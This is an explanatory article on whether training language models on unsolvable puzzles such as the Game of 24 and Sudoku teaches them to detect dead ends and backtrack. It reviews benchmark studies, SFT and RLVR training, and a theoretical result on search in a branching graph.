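# Training language models on unsolvable problems to teach dead-end detection and backtracking

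## What dead ends, unsolvable problems and backtracking are

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate work before they give an answer. On a hard problem, some of that work does not lead to a solution, and the model has to notice this, return to an earlier point and try something else. Computer scientists call this backtracking. Models often do it badly. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) found backtracking failures in 89.2% of the wrong answers that QwQ, an open reasoning model from 2025, gave on problems that require carrying out an algorithm step by step. One proposed remedy is to train models on problems that have no solution, which raises the question of whether this practice can make them better at solving problems that do have one.

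One reason to train language models on unsolvable problems is that most hard problems contain unsolvable ones. A small arithmetic puzzle can illustrate this.

### The Game of 24 as a search

In the Game of 24 the player gets four numbers and must make 24 from them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, an early attempt to make language models search, use the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. Three steps solve it:

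- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13
- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6
- 6 × 4 = 24

When a model writes steps like these before its answer, the text is called its chain of thought. The partly completed solution at any point is a state. Yao and colleagues define a state as the problem together with the steps so far, but only the remaining numbers determine whether 24 can still be reached.

Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so the puzzle has up to 36 first steps. Each first step can be followed by up to 18 second steps, and each of those by up to 6 third steps. Together they form a search tree, with the starting numbers as the root and each step as a branch. The tree has up to 3,888 paths from top to bottom, many of them duplicates.

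Depth-first search is the standard way to search such a tree. It follows one branch down until it either reaches a solution or cannot continue. Then it returns to the parent, the state one step earlier, and takes the next untried branch. When every branch of a state has failed, it goes up another level. On a finite tree, it finds a solution if there is one. If it returns to the root with nothing left to try, it has proved that there is none. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of puzzle tests for language models, describes the Game of 24 in the same terms, with each move either applying an operation to two of the remaining numbers or undoing an operation.

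Now suppose the player begins with 13 + 10 = 23. That leaves 4, 9 and 23, and there are at most 108 ways to go on, none of which makes 24. The closest is 23 + 4 ÷ 9, which is about 23.44. This state is a dead end because no further steps lead from it to a solution, although the original puzzle has one.

The player has broken no rule, however, which is why the dead end is hard to see. Had the player used the 13 twice, anyone could find the mistake by looking back over the steps, but recognizing a dead end requires looking ahead. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction in Sudoku, where two 1s in a row break a rule, while a grid with no such clash may still be impossible to complete. Some dead ends are easy to spot. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives the example of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to marked squares, in which a box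 in a corner can never move again. But the paper also points out that identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a dead end more narrowly, as a non-solution state from which the solver can directly reach only states it has already visited. Under this definition, 4, 9, 23 becomes a dead end only after the player has tried the possible next moves, whereas under the broader one it is a dead end as soon as the player writes 13 + 10. The broader definition is the one that matters for training, because the point of detecting a dead end is to avoid working through everything beneath it.

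### A dead end is an unsolvable problem

The puzzle of making 24 from the numbers 4, 9 and 23 has no solution. It is a complete puzzle even for someone who has not seen where the numbers came from.

In automated planning, a program looks for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) defines dead ends in terms of unsolvable problems. If s is a state that the program can reach in a problem P, then P[s] is the same problem with s as its starting state. The state s is alive if P[s] has a solution and a dead end if it doesn't. An unsolvable problem is therefore one whose starting state is a dead end.

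Because of this equivalence, a model that could reliably recognise unsolvable problems would have the test that a backtracking search needs for whether a state is worth continuing. The training material is also easy to produce, at least for puzzles, because one solvable puzzle yields many unsolvable ones and a program can label them with certainty. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels Game of 24 puzzles by enumerating every possible expression, using exact fractions so that rounding errors cannot hide a solution.

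This equivalence does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in both settings. An unsolvable problem is presented at the start, perhaps with a hint that it may have no answer. The model reaches a dead end partway through its own work, after a long stretch of text that treats the current approach as promising, and nobody asks it whether to go on. It should then go back and try another approach, whereas the right response to an unsolvable problem is to say so and stop. A model could therefore become very good at handling unsolvable problems while learning little about backtracking.

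### Three cases that look alike

The numbers 4, 9 and 23 are a dead end inside a solvable problem, so the solver has to go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13.

The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 are an unsolvable problem because the most anyone can make from them is 4. Backtracking cannot help, because every state in the tree, including the root, is a dead end.

The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 have a solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), although they look hopeless too. The bracket equals one third, and 8 divided by one third is 24. A model that considers only whole-number intermediate results will never find this solution. It can honestly report only that it found no solution, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

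In all these cases the model sees the same thing, a list of failed attempts. Peng and colleagues argue that whether a problem has a solution is separate from whether it is hard for a given model, and that current models confuse the two. A model may mistake a contradiction for difficulty and confidently answer a question that has no answer. It may also make a false rejection, abandoning a line of work or calling a problem unsolvable when a solution exists.

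Only a proof can distinguish the cases. For four 1s, the proof fits on one line. For 4, 9 and 23, it requires checking 108 continuations, which is tedious but possible within a chain of thought. For a large Sudoku or an open question in mathematics, there may be no feasible proof either way, and the model has to guess.

A depth-first search that wrongly rejects a state loses every solution beneath it, perhaps permanently, while one that wrongly keeps a dead state only wastes time. This is a strong reason for a classical search program to reject nothing without proof. Such caution is less practical for a language model, because its output length is limited and exploring a dead end may leave too few tokens for the branch that would have worked.

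### The skills that make up backtracking

Backtracking can be divided into four skills: noticing failure, choosing where to return to, remembering what was tried, and continuing differently. A model can fail at any of them, and training that improves one may not improve the others.

Suppose that a model has written 13 + 10 = 23 and then 23 + 9 = 32, which leaves 4 and 32. These can make 36, 28, 128, 8, a negative number or a fraction, but not 24. Noticing failure means recognising that 24 is out of reach, ideally one step sooner, when 4, 9 and 23 were left.

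The model must then decide how far back to go. One step back, it has 4, 9 and 23, which is also a dead end, so it should return to the start. A model that has instead written 10 − 4 = 6 and then 6 + 9 = 15, leaving 13 and 15, is also stuck, but it can still reach the solution by going back one step to 6, 9 and 13. Starting again would discard a good move. The best return point is the latest state that can still be completed. Depth-first search does not need to know where that is, because it retreats one level at a time and exhausts each level before leaving it. Some constraint solvers, programs built for puzzles of this kind, jump back several levels at once when they can prove that the choices in between did not cause the failure. A language model can do either, but to jump well it must judge which earlier states can still be completed, which is the same judgement it makes when it detects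 a dead end.

An ordinary program can easily remember what it has tried by keeping a list of its open choices and the states it has visited. A language model normally has only the text it has written so far, and Lu and colleagues suggest that it tends to notice repetition in recent text but miss it further back. A failed branch, meaning a sequence of steps that led to a dead end or broke a rule, helps only if the model can still use it a few thousand words later.

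A model that abandons an approach does not necessarily continue differently. It can announce a new approach and then write 10 + 13 where it had written 13 + 10. Lu and colleagues show a reasoning model working on a puzzle with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. The model alternates between the same two ideas until it reaches its output limit, although 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) solves the puzzle.

Their catalogue of errors fits this division fairly well. It includes stopping early or skipping parts of the tree for want of any criterion for backtracking, returning to the wrong state, revisiting old states, and looping. They also work out what skipped branches cost. Picture a tree that forks in two at every level and is d levels deep, with solutions at m of its tips. At each fork the searcher has a chance p of overlooking one of the two branches and everything beneath it. With q = 1 − p, the chance of finding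 at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

If q is 0.9 and there is one solution, the chance of success is 39% at depth 10 and about 5% at depth 30. With five solutions, it is 91% at depth 10 and 21% at depth 30. The 91% could easily be mistaken for competence. The Game of 24 is only three steps deep, so a model can do well on it with habits that would make it fail on a longer problem.

Unsolvable problems give a model direct practice in noticing failure. They may also help it choose which earlier step to return to, for the reason given above. It is much less obvious why they would improve its memory of failed branches or its tendency to try something new.

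### How the training works

Most attempts to teach these skills use one or both of two kinds of training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this as adjusting the model to produce each of the example's tokens (words or parts of words) from the tokens before it. SFT can therefore teach backtracking, but only if the examples contain it. It also teaches whatever else they contain, including mistakes, unless the designer excludes those parts from what the model is trained to imitate.

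In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that replaces a reward model, which is trained to score quality, with a verification function. For the Game of 24, the function only has to check that the expression equals 24 and uses each number once. For an unsolvable puzzle, it can mark "no solution" as correct only if the puzzle is already known to be unsolvable, which exhaustive checking can establish. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made famous, the reward depends on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning before it. Training therefore encourages backtracking only to the extent that it leads to more correct answers.

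Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimization, that needs less memory. The older method trains an additional network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives a score called its advantage:

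advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The rarer correct attempts are, the larger the advantage each one gets. Each attempt gets a single score, so if it reaches the correct answer after three needless detours, training reinforces the detours too.

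If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, discards problems on which the attempts are all right or all wrong and samples others to replace them. Equal rewards are an especially serious difficulty with unsolvable problems. If a model answers 1, 1, 1, 1 with a false equation in all 16 attempts, GRPO has nothing to reinforce until at least one attempt ends with the statement that there is no solution.

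## Measuring whether a model fails to backtrack

Training a model to detect dead ends makes sense only if missed dead ends cause its wrong answers. A wrong answer after thousands of words of reasoning may come from a dead end the model didn't notice, but it may also come from a misread number, a copying error, or a good idea dropped too soon, and these need different remedies. One finding is that 89.2% of QwQ's wrong answers contain a backtracking failure, but this is weaker evidence that missed dead ends caused those errors than it seems.

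### Carrying out algorithms by hand

To build LongReasonArena, Ding and colleagues took exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise writing algorithms. The model gets an exercise with one specific input and has to work out the answer step by step in its chain of thought, without writing a program. For each exercise, GPT-5 wrote a random input generator. The researchers kept the exercise only if the generator produced ten valid inputs in a row that together caused more than 90% of the lines in the reference solution to run.

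A problem's difficulty is measured by the number of lines of code its reference solution executes, counting a line inside a loop each time it runs. Level 1 covers 100 to 10,000 lines, Level 2 up to 100,000 and Level 3 up to a million. At ten or more tokens per line, working through every line of a Level 3 problem would take at least a million tokens. The inputs are short, with a median of 2,702 tokens at Level 3, so the difficulty comes from the computation.

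A model can answer some exercises correctly without finishing the search. For example, one exercise asks for all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to zero. When the list contains none, a model can try a few sets, give up, and correctly answer that there are none. Ding and colleagues therefore dropped every exercise on which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved five out of five Level 3 samples. Training on unsolvable problems has the same difficulty, since a correct "no solution" may be a guess.

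GPT-5, from 2025, got 84.2% of Level 1 problems right, 48.3% of Level 2 and 27.8% of Level 3. QwQ got 56.2%, 20.6% and 13.4%. Accuracy falls in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in length lowers it by about the same number of percentage points. For GPT-5, the drop is about 26 points, based on the median length of each level. For the weaker Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, raising the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points at any level.

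To look at backtracking more closely, they gave QwQ word searches. The model has to trace a word through neighbouring cells of a letter grid without using any cell twice, which requires depth-first search but no arithmetic. As the word got longer on a grid of fixed size, accuracy fell almost linearly, and QwQ was struggling by the time the search was 20 steps deep. In one trace (the written record of a single attempt), it repeatedly follows the same eight-cell path and gets stuck in the same place. It then writes that it will take a different route, but takes one it has already tried. On average, QwQ found only 4.9 distinct partial paths per puzzle.

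The trace is a clear example of a model that cannot use its own failed branches. The averages are harder to interpret. A grid may hold only a few partial paths for a given word, so an average of 4.9 could be a small share of them or nearly all. Accuracy also falls with length on tasks that need no backtracking, such as Two Sum, in which the model looks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. QwQ's accuracy again fell steadily as the list grew, and reached zero at 1,000 numbers. Although 98% of its equations were correct, it failed because it did not recognise that the number it needed had already appeared, or because it gave the wrong position for it.

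### What the 89.2% figure leaves open

The general analysis used GPT-5 to check traces from across the benchmark in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer for two kinds of failure. In a retrieval failure, the model forgot or misread something from earlier in its work. In a backtracking failure, it did not explore alternatives adequately, or it kept rechecking the same reasoning without changing anything important. GPT-5 found retrieval failures in 71.1% of the wrong answers and backtracking failures in 89.2%.

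The two figures add up to 160.3%, so at least 60.3% of the wrong answers contain both a retrieval failure and a backtracking failure. Both may often come from the same lapse, since a model that forgets it has tried a path will try it again, and the judge can then record both failures.

The definition of a backtracking failure is also very broad. When a model gets a search problem wrong, the right answer is always an alternative it did not reach, so nearly any wrong answer could count as inadequate exploration. The output limit makes this worse, because QwQ could write at most 32,000 tokens, while Ding and colleagues estimate that Level 2 problems take at least 100,000. Going by QwQ's accuracy and the number of problems at each level, about 82% of its wrong answers came from Levels 2 and 3. A longer limit might not have corrected those answers, given what happened with Qwen3-8B, but QwQ could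 hardly have explored the alternatives adequately within 32,000 tokens.

The most serious gap is that nobody applied the same labels to QwQ's correct answers. If GPT-5 had found backtracking failures in 85% of those too, the 89.2% rate among wrong answers would explain almost nothing about why QwQ got them wrong.

Ding and colleagues make one comparison of this kind, for a narrower behaviour they call harmful oscillation, in which a model moves from one wrong answer to another, goes back to a result it has rejected and repeats its checks. On Level 1 problems, GPT-5 counted 0.2 oscillations per correct trace and 1.03 per wrong one. This large difference is the best evidence in the study that going in circles is related to failure. But the wrong traces were also much longer, and the count is not adjusted for length. A model that cannot find the answer keeps writing, which gives it more opportunities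 to go in circles, so the circling may be a result of the failure rather than a cause.

So QwQ, one model from early 2025, often goes in circles when it fails. Whether this is the main reason it fails remains unknown.

### Testing one state at a time

Researchers can avoid interpreting long traces by showing a model a single state and asking about it. For their FineReason tests, Chen and colleagues ran a depth-first search over each puzzle to find which states could still lead to a solution. They then sampled 500 states from each of four kinds of puzzle.

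In the first test, state checking, the model receives the rules, a half-finished puzzle and one next move known to fail, and must determine whether the puzzle can still be completed. Half of the Sudoku states were dead ends. Three of the six models, including GPT-4o, detected fewer than 7% of these, while Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, a reasoning model from 2024, detected 87.2%. The false-rejection rates in the table were calculated from Chen and colleagues' precision figures.

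| Model, on Sudoku | Dead ends detected | Solvable states wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | about 2% |
| o1 | 73.2% | about 11% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 87.2% | about 48% |

GPT-4o classified almost every grid as solvable. Gemini detected the most dead ends, but it also rejected nearly half of the solvable grids, so a search that relied on its classifications would discard nearly half of the good states. OpenAI's o1 was by far the best of the three overall, although it detected fewer dead ends than Gemini.

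The same models performed quite differently on the Game of 24, where GPT-4o detected 95.6% of dead ends but also rejected about 30% of the solvable states. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, since a Sudoku can take dozens more moves to fail, while the Game of 24 takes at most three. The models also made more mistakes on Sudoku grids with more empty cells.

The second test, state transition, measures whether a model acts correctly at a dead end, separately from whether it can recognize one. The prompt specifies whether the puzzle can still be completed, and the model has to make exactly one move, either forward to a new state if it can or back to the parent state if it can't. On Sudoku, o1 made the correct move 70.2% of the time, Gemini 48.8% and GPT-4o 38.8%. Most models were much better at going forward than at going back, and for every model the most common error was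 failing to return to the parent state.

That result is striking because the models no longer had to notice the dead end themselves. But the test gives credit only for going back exactly one level. A model that goes back two levels at once gets no credit, even if the parent is also a dead end and going back two is better. A model also gets no credit for erasing a digit and writing a new one in a single move, which was the second most common error among the reasoning models. Some of the failures therefore come from not following an instruction about the size of a move, which matters little when a model is working freely.

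A model can judge single states correctly and still fail to solve the whole puzzle. On the Game of 24, o1 judged 97.4% of states correctly but solved only 54.1% of the puzzles from the start.

These results are all from early 2025 and cover models released in 2024 or earlier. Tests on whole puzzles later in 2025 show that models still struggled with deep searches. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models, including GPT-5 and o3, on freshly generated problems. It reports accuracy of 80% to 90% on 4-by-4 Sudoku grids and less than 10% on 9-by-9 grids.

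This collapse doesn't establish a failure to backtrack. A falling score doesn't show which skill failed, because the size of a puzzle is a poor guide to how much backtracking it requires. On graph colouring, another search puzzle in the same study, the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 100% to 77% when the number of points rose from 12 to 40. On cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for the digits of a sum, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words can bring more constraints, which can expose a wrong guess sooner.

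### Following a whole search

These studies lack a record of free reasoning in which every state has a reliable label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *ARBOR*. They collected 11,718 attempts by Qwen3-8B at three tasks: the Game of 24, logic puzzles about who lives in which house (ZebraLogic), and planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order (PlanBench).

A language model translates each step of the text into a simple operation, such as deriving a result, assuming something, checking it or ruling it out. An ordinary program then replays these operations to build the tree of states that the model being tested visited. The program computes whether a correct solution is still reachable from each state, so the translating model never has to judge whether a branch was worth pursuing. Fixed rules compare each step with the tree and mark eleven kinds of error.

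For each of five errors, the table gives the share of attempts that contain it and two odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means attempts with the error end in a wrong answer as often as attempts without it, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a wrong answer are twice as high. The first ratio compares attempts of similar length at the same task. The second compares attempts at the same problem, using the 785 problems that Qwen3-8B got right at least once and wrong at least once. Both ratios leave out attempts that hit the token limit.

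| Error | Attempts with it | Odds ratio, same task | Odds ratio, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a step that earlier results or the rules do not allow | 74% | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| Getting a check wrong | 48% | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Ruling out a workable branch | 30% | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Dropping a workable branch without ruling it out | 47% | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Working in a branch already ruled out | 56% | 0.66 | 0.90 |

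Only the first error in the table clearly distinguishes wrong attempts from correct ones at the same problem. Li and colleagues call the broader category it belongs to unsupported deduction, and conclude that these are the errors that lead to wrong answers. In one of their examples, the model is given the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10. It computes 10 − 8 = 2, then 6 ÷ 2 = 3, then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. Its check catches the unused 4 but not the repeated 8. On the Game of 24, 65% of wrong answers depended on a step of this kind, compared with 1% of correct answers. On every task, Qwen3-8B caught fewer than a third of these steps when checking its own work.

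Dead-end training may not fix wrong answers in which the model uses a number twice. That error breaks a rule rather than reaching a dead end, and practice at spotting dead ends may not help a model spot broken rules.

False rejections look less harmful. A model in the study could explicitly rule out a workable branch or just wander away from it, and neither made a wrong answer clearly more likely. Li and colleagues conclude that false rejections waste tokens instead. After ruling out a workable branch, Qwen3-8B went back to it only 5% of the time. The median share of an attempt's tokens generated between the rejection and the return, or the end of the attempt if the model never returned, was 37.5%. For branches it merely dropped, the median was 20.8%.

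These percentages are upper limits on the waste, because they count everything the model wrote after leaving the branch, including work that led to the answer. Wasted tokens could easily have kept the model from solving a puzzle on ZebraLogic, where 783 attempts hit the limit of 8,192 tokens and only 82 finished with a wrong answer. However, attempts in which the model ruled out a workable branch were no more likely than others to hit the limit.

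None of the eleven errors covers a model that keeps working in a dead end. Li and colleagues measure this separately, as the share of tokens spent on steps that contain none of those errors but can no longer lead to a correct solution. On ZebraLogic, the share was 25% in attempts that finished and 58% in attempts that ran out of tokens. The figures were 32% and 46% for the Game of 24, and 50% and 65% for PlanBench. The shares are large even in attempts that finished. Part of the gap between the two groups is automatic, because an attempt that finishes correctly must have spent some of its tokens on steps that led to a solution.

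Qwen3-8B returned to 23% of the dead regions it had left, and these returns took up about 16% of the tokens it spent in dead ends. In 78% of the returns, it had never ruled the region out. Its main difficulty on these tasks was therefore noticing dead ends, and forgetting them was secondary. QwQ's behaviour on the word search suggests the opposite. The models and tasks differ too much to say which pattern is more typical, but training on unsolvable problems should help more with Qwen3-8B's.

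The labels may contain errors. The step that translates text into operations agreed with the reference labels at least 89% of the time on each task, so errors could build up over hundreds of steps. Human annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions they examined, but only 32% of the dropped branches, because the text rarely shows whether a branch was still workable. All the main results come from one small model on tasks with a finite number of states.

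### Losing track of the state

Another explanation for these failures is that models lose track of the current state. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state exactly, and they attribute the errors to a limit on how well the attention mechanism carries that state forward. In their main task, the model must rearrange a list into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of these puzzles when the shortest solution took 10 swaps and 34% when it took 30.

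State transposition accounts for 35% of the failed traces and misapplied operations for 27%. Another 21% stopped too early, 11% went in circles, and 6% were completely made up. Circular reasoning is the category closest to a backtracking failure, and its 11% share is far below 89.2%.

The main task, however, has no dead ends. The model can undo any swap, so it can reach the target from every possible arrangement. Because there are no dead ends for the model to miss, one would expect a small share of backtracking errors.

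The result does show that long chains of exact steps go wrong even without dead ends. The same happens in the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another and a simple procedure gives the solution without search. On a 127-move puzzle, Srivastava and colleagues report that ordinary models went wrong at about move 23 and reasoning models at about move 89. The reasoning models also tried to correct themselves, with what the researchers call an "error introduction rate" of 87.6%. Such a model would do badly on a deep Sudoku whether or not it could recognise a dead end.

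These studies disagree partly about terminology. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that diagnose patients and faults in computer systems, where dead ends are less clear than being left with 7 and 9 in the Game of 24. It describes four failures, including failed backtracking, where a model persists with a wrong hypothesis because no hard rule forces it to stop. Another is context drift, where a model loses track of its progress and returns to hypotheses that the evidence has already ruled out.

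Ding and colleagues say a model has failed to backtrack when it keeps returning to an idea it has rejected. Luo and colleagues would attribute the same behavior to context drift, Li and colleagues would call it repetition, and Guo and colleagues would classify it as circular reasoning. Because the studies categorize this behavior differently, their percentages are not directly comparable.

### How to diagnose a particular model

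A developer can combine the better parts of these methods to get a clearer answer than any one study provides.

The first step is to sample attempts at puzzles for which a program can compute whether any given state is still solvable, such as the Game of 24, small Sudokus or logic grids. The model should solve each puzzle only some of the time, so that correct and wrong attempts at the same puzzle can be compared. If a model solves a puzzle 10% of the time, three attempts will include both a success and a failure in 27% of cases, while eight attempts will do so in 57%. Attempts that hit the output limit should be counted separately, since the model might have solved the puzzle with a higher limit.

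It also helps to include a task of similar length with no dead ends, such as the Tower of Hanoi. If the model fails just as early on that task, its failures probably have little to do with backtracking.

Labeling starts with finding where the model loses track of the puzzle's state. Guo and colleagues apply the model's moves to the true starting state and look for the first step where the result differs from what the model claims. After that step the model is no longer working on the real puzzle, so it makes sense to count search errors only up to there. A solver can then mark each earlier state as solvable or dead, so that the errors can be counted.

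| What to count | Out of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that misstate the state or break a rule | All attempts | Keeping track |
| Dead ends that the model leaves within a fixed number of steps | Dead ends it enters | Noticing failure |
| Returns to the latest state that can still be completed | Departures from dead ends | Choosing where to return |
| Repeats of a failed branch | Departures from dead ends | Remembering it and continuing differently |
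| Solvable states that the model abandons or rules out | Solvable states it visits | False rejection |

The middle column matters as much as the first because wrong attempts tend to be longer, and longer attempts contain more of every behavior, good and bad. Dividing by the number of opportunities removes most of this effect.

A language model can translate the text into moves, but it should not decide which branches were dead ends or see whether the final answer was right. Counting phrases such as "alternatively" is not a good substitute, because the count mixes good backtracking with bad. Li and colleagues found that half of the changes of direction marked by such phrases left a branch that was a dead end.

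The next step is to compare the error rates in correct and wrong attempts at each puzzle, then average the differences over puzzles. Because both groups are attempts at the same puzzle, its difficulty cannot explain the difference. An error that is equally common in both groups is probably not what makes the answers wrong, although it may still waste tokens. The comparison is also worth repeating between attempts that finished and attempts that ran out of tokens, since this is more likely to reveal tokens wasted on dead ends.

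Even a clear difference is only a correlation, but a small experiment can test for causation. The experimenter takes wrong attempts in which the model entered a dead end and cuts each one off shortly after that point. The model then continues several times from each of three starting points: the cut attempt unchanged, the cut attempt with an added sentence saying that the current state cannot be completed, and the latest solvable state with a short note about the branch that failed. Every continuation gets the same number of remaining tokens. The state-transition test of Chen and colleagues applies the same idea to a single move by giving the model the right verdict and examining what it does with it.

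If the added sentence alone makes many attempts succeed, the model's weakness is in noticing dead ends, and training on unsolvable states addresses that weakness. If only the return to a solvable state helps, the model needs practice at choosing where to go back to. If neither helps, more dead ends in the training data are unlikely to make much difference, and work on accurate state-tracking is a better use of effort. The experiment needs a control that adds the same sentence, falsely, at states that can still be completed. A model that gives up on those just as readily is following the hint without checking it.

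## Why training on correct solutions does not teach backtracking

If a model misses dead ends, its training examples are the first place to look for the cause, because worked solutions almost never contain dead ends.

*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) illustrates this with a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A natural first idea is to compare remainders after dividing both sides by 2. The right side is even, but the left side is also even if a and b are both odd, so there is no contradiction. Dividing by 3 does produce one. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b cannot both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. A textbook would print only the second attempt.

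During SFT on such a textbook, the model only continues from correct steps. When it later works alone, it will sometimes try division by 2, which puts it in a situation none of its examples covered. It may go back, or it may carry on as if the step were a good one, since every step in its examples led towards the answer. Its training has not taught it to do one rather than the other.

### A theorem about forks and branches

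In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a version of this argument for a very simple model that looks for a route through a graph. The route begins at a fork with W branches, each a chain of K links ending in a leaf. Each link is a pair of points with L parallel edges between them, and a single edge connects each link to the next. One leaf is the target. Every other branch is a dead end, which the model can discover only by reaching that branch's leaf.

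The model chooses its next edge based only on the edge it has just travelled and the direction it travelled in. Before fine-tuning, it chooses at random among all the edges at the point it has reached, including the one it arrived by.

The SFT examples are shortest routes from the start to a leaf, so every move in them goes forward. Training changes the model's preference for a move m in a state s in proportion to

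d(s) × [p(m | s) − π(m | s)]

where d(s) is how often the state occurs in the examples, p is the share of examples that make the move there, and π is the probability that the model gives it. A state here is a position together with a direction of travel. No shortest route contains a state in which the model is heading back towards the fork, so d(s) is zero for all of these states, and the model's choices there stay exactly as random as they were before.

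Suppose L is 5 and the model has just reached a wrong leaf. Only one edge touches the leaf, so the model has to turn round. To get back through a link, it then has to choose correctly twice. At the end nearer the leaf, five of the six edges lead back towards the fork. At the other end, only one does, and the other five lead forward. The chance of getting back through the link is therefore 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If the model chooses wrongly even once, it goes all the way to the leaf and has to start again, because SFT has taught it to always keep going forward. It will get back through three links about once in 373 tries, and through ten about once in 374 million.

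RLVR avoids this because the model trains on its own attempts, which include wrong branches. In Wei and Kim's version, an attempt continues until the model finds the target. It earns 1 for arriving and loses a fixed amount for every step. Which of two moves training favours in state s depends on the sign of

d(s) × [h(wrong move) − h(right move)]

averaged over the possible targets. Here d(s) is how often the model itself visits the state, and h is the expected number of steps remaining after the move. Inside a wrong branch, turning back towards the leaf wastes time, so training comes to favour the move towards the fork.

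In this argument, only the length penalty distinguishes efficient attempts from wasteful ones, because every attempt eventually succeeds and earns the same reward for success. Wei and Kim expect a cap on the length of attempts to have much the same effect, though their proof does not cover it.

Early in training, a model that is heading back in the middle of a branch may be leaving a wrong leaf, or it may have turned around by accident on the way to the right one. Training can therefore teach it to move in the wrong direction from some of these states. As the model learns to go forward reliably, accidental turns become rare, and heading back becomes good evidence that it is leaving a wrong leaf. From then on, it learns to keep heading back until it reaches the fork.

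### How large the difference is

After training has converged, the expected search time is of order W × L^K for the SFT model and W × K for the RLVR model, where W is the number of branches, L the number of parallel edges, and K the number of links in each branch. With W = 3 and L = 5, this gives 375 for SFT and 9 for RLVR when K = 3, and about 29 million for SFT and 30 for RLVR when K = 10. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are not step counts.

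The rate for SFT is also too low. Wei and Kim state it as exact, but in their proof each extra link multiplies the time needed to leave a wrong branch by roughly (L + 1)² ÷ L, which is 7.2 when L is 5, so the proof establishes W × L^K only as a lower bound. The expected number of steps can be calculated from their recurrence for the SFT model, and from the standard formula for random walks for the model before fine-tuning.

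| With W = 3 and L = 5 | K = 3 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, SFT | 375 | 29,296,875 |
| Growth rate, RLVR | 9 | 30 |
| Expected steps before fine-tuning | about 440 | about 4,000 |
| Expected steps after SFT | about 3,200 | about 3.2 billion |
| Expected steps after RLVR | 36 | 106 |

The RLVR figures agree with Wei and Kim's simulation, in which the search time for 15 branches of 15 links settled at 900 steps.

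The row for the model before fine-tuning is the most surprising, because it shows that SFT on perfect solutions makes the search in this graph much slower, even though it leaves every backward move unchanged. A model that moves at random often turns the wrong way, but it is just as likely to correct the mistake a step or two later. After SFT, the model follows every wrong turn all the way to the leaf before turning back.

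### The examples matter more than the method

Wei and Kim also trained a fresh copy of the model by SFT on routes that the RLVR model had produced (distillation). The copy's search time is again of order W × K. The first formula explains this result, because the new examples contain wrong branches and the way out of them. This means d(s) is no longer zero for the backward states, and imitation works as well in those states as in any others.

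So despite the paper's title, the problem is the examples rather than SFT. In a further experiment with six branches, Wei and Kim supplied the correct move for a randomly chosen fraction of the backward states, and the search got faster as that fraction increased. This suggests that a designer who wants to train on dead ends could write the missing examples directly instead of waiting for reinforcement learning to produce them.

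However, a language model differs from this toy in several ways. One is that the toy's choices don't depend on which leaf it is told to find, so it can only try branches at random until a checker stops it. Good solvers are good in large part because they choose a promising branch to begin with, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

The toy setting also doesn't require detecting dead ends, because the only available move at a leaf is back. A language model at a dead end can always write another plausible sentence. The theorem covers a simple form of just one of the four skills that make up backtracking, returning to the last real choice.

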